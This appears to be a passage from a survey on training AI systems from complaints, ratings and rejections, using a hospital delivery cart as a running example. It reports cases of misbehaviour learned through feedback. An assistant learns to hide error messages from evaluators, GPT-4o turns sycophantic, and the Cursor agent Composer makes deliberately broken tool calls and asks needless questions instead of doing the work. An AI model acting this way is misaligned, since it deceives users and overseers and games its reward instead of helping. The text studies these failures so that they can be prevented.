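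Evidence is contradictory on whether voter turnout can serve as a general measure of how willing people are to complain. In the tree data, turnout was higher where people reported faster. Boxer and colleagues associate higher turnout with more unreported heating problems. White and Trump (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of 311 Data*, find that areas with more 311 calls have lower turnout but more campaign donations, and warn against treating calls as a general measure of participation. A hospital should therefore measure reporting for the cart itself, rather than use a reporting rate estimated from complaints about meals or parking.

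### When a few people file most of the complaints

Reporting rates differ between individuals even more than between groups. The US Federal Aviation Administration received 26,390 noise complaints and inquiries from 6,947 people in 2025, according to its *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns*. Of these, 168 people sent 16,291, or 62%, an average of 97 each. Everyone else sent about 1.5 on average. One person in Denton, Texas, sent 3,387.

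Dourado and Russell (2016) had already found this concentration in *Airport Noise NIMBYism*. In 2015, 6,852 of the 8,760 complaints to Washington's Reagan National Airport came from a single home. At Denver's airport, one person who lived 30 miles away made 73% of the complaints. Dourado and Russell conclude that a small minority may have made noise rules too strict.

Their figures show that the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many people object, but not that the rules are too strict, because people who never call may also dislike the noise. The FAA is more cautious and says the pattern raises questions about what drives frequent reporting. It also notes that one person may send many automatically generated emails, in which case the number of emails is a poor guide to how often the noise was bad.

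Inverse weighting makes this problem worse if it uses one reporting rate for a whole group. Suppose one nurse sends 15 of the 20 complaints about delay. If the hospital assumes that nurses report 1 in 5 grievances, it counts those 15 complaints as 75 grievances, although this nurse may report every delay and have only 15. Each patient complaint counts as 50 grievances, so one persistent patient could determine the weight.

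A better method than counting people instead of complaints is to give each person their own reporting rate in the model and pull the rates of people who rarely complain towards the group's average. Counting people would leave six nurses at most, and would treat somebody the cart delays every day like somebody it delayed once. To estimate the individual rates, the hospital would need to know who sent each complaint and roughly how often the cart affected them, which is feasible for staff with a rota but much harder for visitors.

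### Why ratings alone cannot reveal quality

Chatbot ratings seem to offer more information than complaints, because satisfied users can respond too. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, show why this is still not enough. For each topic, the company sees two numbers, the share of conversations with a thumbs-up and the share with a thumbs-down:

thumbs-up share = q × r₊

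thumbs-down share = (1 − q) × r₋

Here q is the share of good answers, r₊ is the response rate of satisfied users and r₋ that of dissatisfied ones. There are two equations for three unknowns. Suppose 1,000 conversations bring 50 of each rating. All three rows in this table fit exactly:

| Good answers | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
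| 71% | 7% | 17.5% |
| 80% | 6.25% | 25% |

All three rows would still fit if the company had a million conversations with the same proportions. It can choose among them only if it knows something about how users respond. For example, if it knows that satisfied users respond 7% of the time, q must be 71%.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on 10,232 answers from language models, grouped into 18 topics. They counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, as it had for 62.5% of them. They then simulated users who rated only some of the answers. Dissatisfied users were more likely to respond than satisfied users, by a factor chosen at random for each topic, up to a limit that the researchers varied. The table gives the error in the estimated share of good answers, in percentage points.

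| Largest possible factor | Plain average of the ratings | Inverse weighting by topic | With outside knowledge of response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 36 | 25 | 8 |
| 30 | 43 | 31 | 13 |

The paper's abstract gives the error of the plain average as 25 to 43 points. The detailed results start at 2.5, so the 25 is probably a typo for 2.5.

Inverse weighting fails here because it uses one response rate per topic, while the bias comes from satisfied and dissatisfied users responding at different rates within each topic. More elaborate statistical models that lacked outside knowledge also had large errors, between 22 and 33 points at a limit of 10. One of them beat inverse weighting at the two highest limits but did worse at the two lowest. The successful model assumed that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users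 are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with room for error in both figures. This reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points over the whole range of limits.

In 50 repetitions at a limit of 10, the model's 95% interval always contained the true value, but it was typically 40 points wide, so much uncertainty remained. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the model did worse than a plain average because it corrected for a bias that did not exist. The simulation was also designed to be close to the model's assumptions. Simulated satisfied users responded between 2% and 12% of the time, which averages to the 7% the model assumed.

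Real companies would have to estimate these figures. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest doing this from the ratings, by provisionally assuming that half of the answers are good. In the example with 50 ratings of each kind, this gives a response rate of 10% for both groups. Putting 10% back into the equations gives q = 50%, which is the value the company assumed. They argue that wide margins make the procedure safe, but its central estimate still comes from the assumption. Companies that train a model on such ratings also have this problem (see "Training language models on users' negative feedback").

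A small random survey would provide outside knowledge. If the hospital picks 100 deliveries at random and asks the people affected, it can tell whether 10% or 40% were bad, since the standard error is at most 5 points. If 40% were bad, the complaint rate of 0.02 means that people reported 1 in 20 bad deliveries. The hospital can then use complaints to track the cart's performance until the next survey, as long as people's willingness to complain doesn't change.

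### Harms that nobody sees

A survey doesn't help with harms that people never noticed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for comparison-based RLHF when evaluators see only part of what a system does. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages, so that the log shows nothing when an installation fails.

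An evaluator who sees nothing in the log may think the assistant skipped the step, which is better than trying it and failing. If they think concealment is unlikely enough, they will prefer that log, and training will teach the assistant to hide its errors. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF finds the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues prove that when this behaviour is not actually the best, it has at least one of two faults. Evaluators overestimate it more than they would the best behaviour, or it gives up real value to keep them from underestimating it.

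Knowing exactly what evaluators see and believe may not solve the problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so comparing logs cannot reveal how much the evaluator would object to the instruction that hides errors. In four small tests, a learner that took the evaluator's limited view into account found the best behaviour three times, and an ordinary learner never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

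Their theory concerns comparisons, but its logic probably applies more strongly to complaints. An evaluator at least knows there is something to judge, while a patient who sleeps through a near pass doesn't. The reporting rate for passes during sleep is therefore zero, and inverse weighting would have to divide zero complaints by zero.

The cart's sensors can help correct for near passes that people don't notice. If people notice only half of the near passes, complaints per near pass fall by half and the estimated weight falls from 4 to 2, even if the hospital has corrected for people who noticed and kept quiet. The designers can avoid this error by estimating the weight only from near passes in front of people who were awake, then applying it to all near passes. This assumes that an unseen near pass is as bad as a seen one, which seems reasonable if the main concern is the risk of a collision.

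Using a separate feature for night passes removes this protection, though it might otherwise make the cost function more accurate. If patients sleep through every night pass, they won't complain, so the cart will learn a weight of zero for night passes and favor routes past sleeping people. If the cart's wheels carry an infection from ward to ward, neither complaints nor the cart's three features will show it, and somebody will have to test the wheels to find out.

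### Why people keep quiet

The hospital can try to raise a low reporting rate instead of correcting for it. If patients reported 1 grievance in 5, as the nurses do, the standard error of their estimate would fall from 71 to 22. But to raise the rate, the hospital needs to know what keeps people from complaining.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, investigated this for chatbots. They cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which only about 4% contain feedback from the user. Much of it is as vague as "wrong". From interviews with 16 users, 11 of them experienced, they identified four barriers:

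- The chatbot loses track of the goal even after a correction, so users start again or do the task themselves.
- Users cannot easily check whether an answer is true, and under time pressure they don't try.
- They know that something is wrong but can't put it into words.
- Giving enough detail takes effort, so they repeat the request or send a few words.

Some of the inexperienced users did not know they could give feedback. The interviews can't show how common each barrier is, but they suggest that which users stay silent is not random. People who can't check an answer will complain about its tone or length and miss its false claims. A system that learns from their complaints will therefore put too much weight on faults that are easy to see.

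Sharma and colleagues then built an interface with six aids, each aimed at one of the barriers. Twenty people used both this interface and the ordinary ChatGPT one, and they gave better feedback, more often, with the aids. The hospital could similarly put a sign on the cart that says how to complain and add a button for "too close". These would probably help visitors more than patients who can't leave their beds, so the hospital would have to estimate each group's reporting rate again. Otherwise, it might conclude from a rise in complaints that the cart was driving worse.

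### Selection in comparison panels

Comparison-based RLHF also has selection problems. A paid panel consists of people who saw the offer, had the time and found the pay acceptable. They may never have been in a hospital bed while a cart went by. If the hospital recruits from its own wards instead, the sickest patients will be unable to take part and the busiest nurses will refuse. Panel members can also judge only what the software shows them, a situation Lang and colleagues analyse.

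Designers can instead choose whom to ask and about what. They can invite 100 nurses and 100 patients, rather than starting with 20 people from one group and 2 from the other. They can also show recordings of near passes at night, which no sleeping patient would report, and ask about those.

Whoever asks for comparisons also knows how many people did not answer, which limits how wrong the result can be. Suppose the hospital asks 100 patients to compare routes A and B. Sixty answer, and 45 of them prefer A. Whatever the other 40 think, between 45% and 85% of the 100 prefer A. By contrast, if 1,000 deliveries lead to 20 complaints and there is no record of who noticed what, the share of bad deliveries could be anything from 2% to 100%.

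## Training language models on users' negative feedback

The cart's designers could turn a complaint into a bound on a weight because they had listed three features and knew how much of each a route contained. A language model has no such list. Its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, determine the probability it gives to each possible reply to a prompt. When a user rejects a reply, the developer can make that reply less likely, but has no equivalent of the cart's near-pass weight to adjust.

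Suppose the hospital adds a language model to the cart to answer staff questions. While the cart is waiting for a lift, a nurse asks when the linen will arrive. The model has three possible replies, and the nurse rejects the first.

| Reply | Original probability | After the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| "Soon" | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| "In ten minutes" (a made-up time) | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| "It's waiting for a lift, so I don't know" | 0.2 | 0.38 |

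Here the developer has lowered the probability of "Soon" to 0.05 and otherwise kept the model as close as possible to the original. The other two replies share the remaining 0.95 in their old ratio of 3 to 2. The made-up time therefore gains more probability than the honest answer, although the nurse expressed no opinion about either. A single comparison between those two replies would have shown which one should gain.

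### Why rejections need a penalty for drift

Developers who have comparisons between replies often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative to comparison-based RLHF that needs no separate reward function. DPO treats β × log(new probability ÷ original probability) as a reply's reward and fits the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of replies. It cannot use a rejected reply that isn't paired with a preferred one.

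Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, removed this restriction. Their method, PMPO, maximises

α × (average log-probability of accepted replies) − (1 − α) × (average log-probability of rejected replies) − β × KL(original model, new model)

The last term penalizes drift, based on the KL divergence between the two models. The method learns only from accepted replies when α = 1 and only from rejected replies when α = 0.

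The penalty comes from the derivation of the training objective. The ideal new model gives each reply its probability under the original model times the chance that people would accept it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A developer can approach this ideal by training the model to imitate accepted replies. If only rejected replies are available, the developer has to write the chance of acceptance as 1 minus the chance of rejection. This splits the objective into a part that makes the rejected replies less likely and a penalty that trains the new model to imitate everything the original model did.

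The derivation also gives the right strength for the penalty, which is 1 divided by the share of the original model's replies that people would reject. For the nurse's question, that is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. The table shows the effects of other values of β.

| β | "Soon" | "In ten minutes" | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 2.11 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
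| Below 2 | Pushed down without end | – | – |

If β is below 2, making "Soon" less likely always improves the objective, however rare the reply already is. All replies depend on the same parameters, so pushing one down indefinitely can damage the others. PMPO uses one β for every prompt, which is a compromise, because a prompt whose bad reply has a probability of 0.2 would need a β of 5.

The experiments support this analysis. On simulated control tasks, learning from rejections alone worked well only with β above about 1, and it could quickly collapse without the penalty. Learning from accepted actions hardly depended on β.

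Rejections could help a lot in these experiments. A simulated robot that learned to stack objects by imitating all the actions in its dataset scored 24. Learning only from accepted actions gave 27, imitation plus rejections gave 77, and combining imitation, accepted actions and rejections gave 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong.

They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts. The model generated four replies to each prompt, and a reward model labeled the best two as accepted and the worst two as rejected. Training on rejected replies alone improved the model, training on both kinds improved it faster, and the results were competitive with DPO. The experiment shows that the objective works with rejected replies, but because the reward model had learned from human comparisons, it doesn't show that users'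 complaints would supply equally good labels.

### Good and bad labels without pairs

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, also used single replies labelled good or bad. They started from the prospect theory of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judge an outcome against a reference point and feel losses more than gains. Let r be log(new probability ÷ original probability) for a reply. The loss that training reduces is

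- for a good reply, λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]
- for a bad reply, λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on each kind of label. The reference point z measures how far the whole model has drifted from the original. It plays a similar role to the tolerance T in the model of bare complaints, except that the software can estimate z.

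Because σ flattens at both ends, a label that strongly contradicts the model has little effect. This protects KTO when a user presses the wrong button, but it can also make KTO ignore a correct label that is hard to learn from.

To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split pairs of replies into separate good and bad examples and trained models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. When the models had not first been trained to imitate good replies, KTO beat DPO on three Llama models, significantly on two of them, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. In another test, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% for one trained with DPO.

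They then discarded up to 90% of the good examples for one Llama model and multiplied the weight of each remaining one by about 13 to compensate. The model still matched or beat DPO. This is the closest the study comes to learning from complaints, but the resemblance is loose. The good examples together still counted for a third more than the bad ones, and every bad reply had originally lost a comparison, whereas a thumbs-down comes with no known alternative.

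KTO would not resolve the nurse's case either if it had no good examples. The loss for "Soon" lowers only the probability of "Soon", and training treats z as a fixed number, so the loss does not favour the honest answer over the made-up time.

### Training only on rejected replies

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) did without examples of good replies because, in the safety data they examined, the replies people preferred were barely less harmful than the rejected ones, and some were toxic. But only lowering the probability of rejected replies can make a model useless.

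Their method, D2O, asks the model for 11 replies of its own to each prompt and trains it to prefer these, on average, to the rejected one:

loss = −log σ(β × average r of its own replies − α × r of the rejected reply)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the model's own replies in place of a reply a person preferred. The table gives results for Alpaca-7B. Two reward models scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). GPT-4 compared each trained model with the original, and ties do not count as wins.

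| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Lowering rejected replies only | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| DPO, about 14,000 pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO, about 330,000 pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |
| D2O without the model's own replies | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| D2O without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |

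D2O reduced harm more than DPO did, even though DPO used over 20 times as many human labels. But the model was instructed to behave morally when it wrote its own replies for training, and without these instructions most of the benefit disappeared (last row). So the developers did supply information about what a good reply looks like, but through instructions instead of labels.

All the methods in the table made the model less helpful. In a test on another model, Duan and colleagues added better examples, selected with help from GPT-4o. Helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78, while harmfulness hardly changed (−15.13 to −15.35). It seems that a model can learn what to avoid from rejections but still needs good examples to learn how to help.

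More recently, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested rejected-only training in mathematics, where a program can check every answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, they trained two models only on their own wrong answers. One of them, Qwen3-4B, then solved 94.0% of the problems in a standard test set at the first attempt, compared with 93.9% after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses both right and wrong answers. Training only on right answers did not improve this model.

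Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to how training redistributes probability. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises that of the alternatives, and those the model already favours rise most. Without a penalty for drift, this widens the existing gaps between the alternatives. Suppose each reply to the nurse were a single token, the unit of text a model produces at one step. If training lowered the probability of "Soon" to 0.05 in small steps, the made-up time would reach about 0.70 and the honest answer 0.25.

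The method therefore depends on the model already being likely to give good answers. Qwen3-4B, with its step-by-step thinking mode on, solved 94.5% of the problems before any of this training. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), negative-only training gave no noticeable improvement in subjects where the model was weak, and positive-only training was more reliable there. This fits the arithmetic, since if the model gave the correct arrival time once in 1,000 replies, rejecting "Soon" would raise that only to about twice in 1,000.

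Models can still learn efficiently from rejections. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that, during one phase of training, an additional negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one. The most useful negative examples were near misses, or plausible but wrong answers. But these are the errors users are least likely to notice and reject.

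There is another obstacle to moving from checked answers to complaints. *NFT* (2025) trains on wrong answers by using an exact relationship:

original model = s × good model + (1 − s) × bad model

Here s is the share of good answers, the good model gives only good answers, and the bad model gives only bad ones. If "Soon" is the only bad reply, s is 0.5, and the good model gives the other two replies with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. But if the nurses report only one bad reply in five, the developers see complaints about 10% of replies and set s to 0.9, and their "good" model still gives the reply "Soon" 44% of the time. They would first have to correct for the reporting rate, as in the previous section.

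Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that rejections are a better signal than preferences, because preferences depend on the person and the situation, whereas people can check errors one by one. In Cheng's account, each prohibition only removes replies, so after enough prohibitions every remaining reply should be roughly acceptable. Cheng also cites KTO as weighting losses more heavily, but by default it weights good and bad examples equally, and Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good examples somewhat more total weight.

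Cheng's argument is plausible for false statements and dangerous instructions, but it doesn't work for tradeoffs. A ban on near passes would rule out all three of the cart's routes, and a language model can satisfy almost any list of prohibitions by refusing to answer. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback.

### What happened when companies used ratings

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the language models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. Meta also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react to a reply with a heart, give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. It kept only the models for continuing and for thumbs-up, which had performed most consistently,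 so no explicit signal of dissatisfaction remained.

They found four biases that made even these models unsafe as a direct target for reinforcement learning:

- Delayed feedback: users often gave no rating when the character asked a clarifying question, but did react to the final answer. The model therefore favoured long answers over questions.
- Ending bias: users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
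- Uneven ratios: some uses, such as romantic role-play, had a different mix of positive and negative ratings from others, such as making images. A model could predict the rating from the type of conversation without judging the reply.
- Confounding context: the models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues therefore used the signals only to help rank candidate replies. For each prompt, a model writes several replies, the software scores them, and the next version of the model learns to imitate the highest-scoring one if its score is high enough. If the scores are biased, the software can pick the wrong reply from this small set. Under reinforcement learning, the model would keep changing its replies to raise the score, and they could end up far from anything people had rated.

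The team's twelfth version showed the effects of too much optimisation. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%, and engagement grew again with the next three versions. It also changed its training data and its guidance to annotators, so the limit may not fully explain the growth. Engagement also measures only how much people use a character, not whether it does them any good.

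OpenAI had a more public failure with ratings. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company still considers a thumbs-down useful, since it usually means something went wrong. But it believes this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

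The weight on user ratings is also a tradeoff weight, but between rewards instead of features. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point less than an honest one on the main reward and 2 points more on user ratings. If ratings have a weight of 0.4, the honest reply scores 0.2 higher overall, but at a weight of 0.6 the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher. The developers have to choose this weight, and they can't work out the right value from the ratings.

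OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials partly count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could share the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions and later called that decision wrong.

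OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of each, so it is difficult to say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The ratings also included thumbs-up, so the episode isn't a test of learning from complaints alone.

### Suggestions that programmers reject

Programmers give negative feedback all day without writing a complaint. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts the user's next change and shows it as a suggestion. The user accepts by pressing the Tab key. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company's engineers explain their reward with a simple version:

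| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The user rejects it | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on other factors, including the size of the suggestion.

The engineers chose the tradeoff weight in these rewards themselves: one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones. With rewards of 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one, the model would make a suggestion only if it expected at least a 50% chance of acceptance. Users' choices show how often they accept suggestions, but not how annoying they find bad ones.

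The reward for acceptance is also essential. If the engineers had used only the −0.25 penalty, any suggestion that might be rejected would have a negative expected reward, and the best policy would be to show nothing.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. Learning from rejections succeeded here, helped by a very favourable setting. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the user either takes a suggestion or doesn't. The engineers could also release a new version and collect fresh data within two hours, so they were learning from reactions to the current model.

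Someone still has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open system that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The system can therefore record a rejection when a programmer has only looked away to answer a colleague.

### Fewer complaints without better service

As with the cart, the number of complaints depends on the reporting rate as well as the number of bad replies. A model can therefore reduce complaints by giving better replies or by giving bad ones that fewer users notice or report. Suppose the made-up time is wrong 60% of the time, but nurses complain about only one wrong time in ten because by then they are busy with something else, which gives 6 complaints per 100 replies. The honest answer is never wrong, but 15 nurses in 100 complain that it is no help,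 so training on complaints would teach the model to make up a time.

Williams and colleagues studied this problem with simulated users in 2024 and found that a model trained on the users' feedback could get better feedback by pleasing or misleading them instead of serving them. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior reduces complaints, and convincing errors often reduce them.

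Cursor's coding agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands, and it learns from how users respond. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor's engineers originally discarded any example in which the agent called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided the negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

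In the other case, which was harder to spot, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some of those questions were useful, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and do the work. The engineers noticed that the share of replies with edits was falling and changed the reward until the share stabilised. At Meta, by contrast, user ratings had discouraged clarifying questions. Whether feedback leads a model to ask too many questions or too few depends on which replies go unrated.

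Jackson and colleagues suggest that reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, is less likely to go unchallenged with real users, because people trying to get work done will object. This is true of a broken tool call, but less so of an error that nobody finds for a month. Jackson and colleagues also expect agents to work on longer tasks and get feedback less often, with each judgement covering a complete result. Users would then find it easier to see whether the work was finished, though they may be less able to check every part of it.

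Live tests of Composer 1.5 showed modest improvements. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The increase in lasting edits makes the drop in complaints more convincing, because an agent that avoided complaints only by asking questions would not have produced more lasting edits.

OpenAI's remedies were mostly changes to testing. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes offer an early version to volunteers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI reported no results for these measures in either statement. Measuring long-term satisfaction should catch advice that users come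 to regret, but not false answers that they never realise are false.

The hospital can fix the problem with the linen question more directly, because the cart records when each delivery arrives. The software can compare every promised time with the actual one and count a wrong promise as a bad reply, whether or not a nurse complained. It can also count "I don't know" as acceptable when the cart is waiting for a lift. With the earlier figures, made-up times would then produce 60 recorded failures per 100 replies instead of 6, and training would no longer favor inventing them.

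## Choosing between complaints and comparisons, and testing the result

Few studies have tested negative feedback directly against comparisons, and most of those used simulated people. In theory, unlimited error-free comparisons narrow down the weights furthest (see "Checking whether the weights can be recovered"). But a hospital gets limited feedback from busy people who make mistakes, so it also needs to know how well each kind of feedback works in practice and how much effort it takes to give.

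### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

The broadest test is in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, where Yannick Metz and colleagues used ten simulated environments, including running robots, a robot arm and highway driving. In each environment, a program generated 10,000 examples of each of six kinds of feedback. Most of the feedback was about stretches of behaviour up to 50 steps long.

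| Feedback | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for one stretch |
| Comparison | Which of two stretches earned more reward |
| Demonstration | A stretch performed by an expert system |
| Correction | The learner's stretch and a better one by the expert from the same starting point |
| Description | An average score for a group of similar situations and actions |
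| Descriptive comparison | Which of two such groups was better |

The researchers fitted a separate reward function to each kind of feedback and trained a new system on each function. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally led to the best behaviour, although demonstrations did best with a swimming robot. In every environment, at least one other kind of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons.

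Rewards learned from corrections and demonstrations matched the true reward less closely than those learned from other types of feedback, but systems trained on them often behaved well. The closeness of the match poorly predicted how well the trained system performed. A simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with rewards that matched poorly, and a four-legged robot did badly with rewards that matched well.

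The first of these results makes sense for the cart, which ranks routes A, B and C correctly with any near-pass weight w between 3 and 5. But a weight in that range can still lead to a mistake in the new building. Metz and colleagues trained and tested each system in the same environment, so their results don't show which kind of feedback would prevent that mistake.

The simulation also favoured corrections. The program kept a correction only if it improved on the original, whereas many of the human corrections in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study were no better than the robot's actions. None of the six kinds of feedback was a bare complaint or a stop. A low rating comes closest, but the program also rated good stretches, and it was never too busy to respond, as a person might be.

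### How real people differ from simulated ones

Simulated people usually judge behaviour by adding up its true reward. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight real people often gave different ratings to runs with similar totals. Systems trained on their ratings still performed only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings.

Comparisons can also conflict with the true reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot behaviour, with each segment's total reward displayed above it. For some pairs, most volunteers still chose the segment with the lower total, because high-scoring movements can look clumsy or indirect.

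Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Total reward favours the first clip because the car hasn't hit anything yet, while regret favours the second. In a simple grid world, regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and rewards learned using the regret model led to behaviour closer to what people wanted.

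Comparisons therefore also depend on an assumption about how people judge, even though the software has an exact record of the options they saw. The hospital can avoid much of this problem by showing complete deliveries that start from the same point. If nothing in the deliveries depends on chance, the two models then make the same predictions.

### The effort of giving feedback

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) measured how demanding four kinds of feedback are. Half of the 144 participants worked on a spacecraft-landing game and half on captions for pictures. Each person gave all four kinds: an example, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a choice between two options, and a mark showing the best part of a video or picture.

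Marking the best part took the longest and was the most frustrating in both tasks. In the landing game, comparisons took longer than demonstrations or thumbs, and people were less confident in them. Participants still ranked comparisons second in both tasks, behind demonstrations in the game and thumbs for the captions.

The study puts corrections in the same category as marking, but its participants made no corrections, so it is weak evidence about how much effort it takes to push a cart. It also doesn't show that complaining is easy, because its participants had a thumbs-down button in front of them, while a patient has to notice the problem, decide it is worth reporting and find out who to tell.

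*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) offers a rough comparison for physical teaching. Twelve people answered comparisons on a screen, and twelve others had guided a robot arm by hand to correct what it had learned. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was also lower for comparisons (17.4 against 24.2), but that difference could be due to chance.

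The effort that comparisons require depends heavily on how the designers choose them. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, asked participants to compare every pair of robot settings and had to impose a 30-minute limit. The same people needed about four minutes for a questionnaire and six to describe their wishes in their own words. This is a good reason not to ask about every pair, but a few well-chosen comparisons would take much less time.

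Two other studies tried to learn more from each minute of participants' time. *CRED* (2026) designs new environments to make comparisons informative, and participants found its questions easier and less mentally demanding than the alternatives. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts spent 21 minutes comparing pairs of behaviours and 21 minutes comparing groups. Group comparisons produced the better system in seven of the ten sessions, although the experts found pairs easier to use.

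### Letting the system choose the kind of feedback

A robot can also weigh effort against information itself. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, describe a system that chooses among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and binary ratings, which are simple verdicts of good or bad. Before each question, it estimates how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about the weights. It then picks the question with the highest value of

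expected information ÷ log(cost of answering)

The experiments set the cost of a demonstration at 20, a correction at 15, a comparison at 10 and a binary rating at 5. The logarithm shrinks these differences, so a correction, which costs 50% more than a comparison, needs to provide only 18% more information for the system to choose it.

When the system ignored cost, it changed the kind of feedback it requested as it learned. In a task with eight unknown weights, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions, then comparisons. In three other tasks, it began with one demonstration and then requested mostly comparisons. When it accounted for cost, it requested more binary ratings. On average across all the tasks, it learned more accurately than systems limited to one kind of feedback.

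This result supports using corrections for a rough estimate and comparisons to refine it, but the simulated teacher never made a mistake. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that a mistaken binary rating can mean the opposite of what the person intended, while a poor demonstration may still be partly right. Their system also requests all its feedback, whereas a hospital can't request a spontaneous complaint. The hospital can still decide when to stop waiting for one and ask a question.

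### One model for several signals

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train one reward function on three kinds of feedback by turning them all into comparisons:

- A demonstration counts as better than small random variations of itself.
- A correction counts as better than the robot's original movement and small random variations of the correction.
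- A ranking counts as a comparison between each pair it contains.

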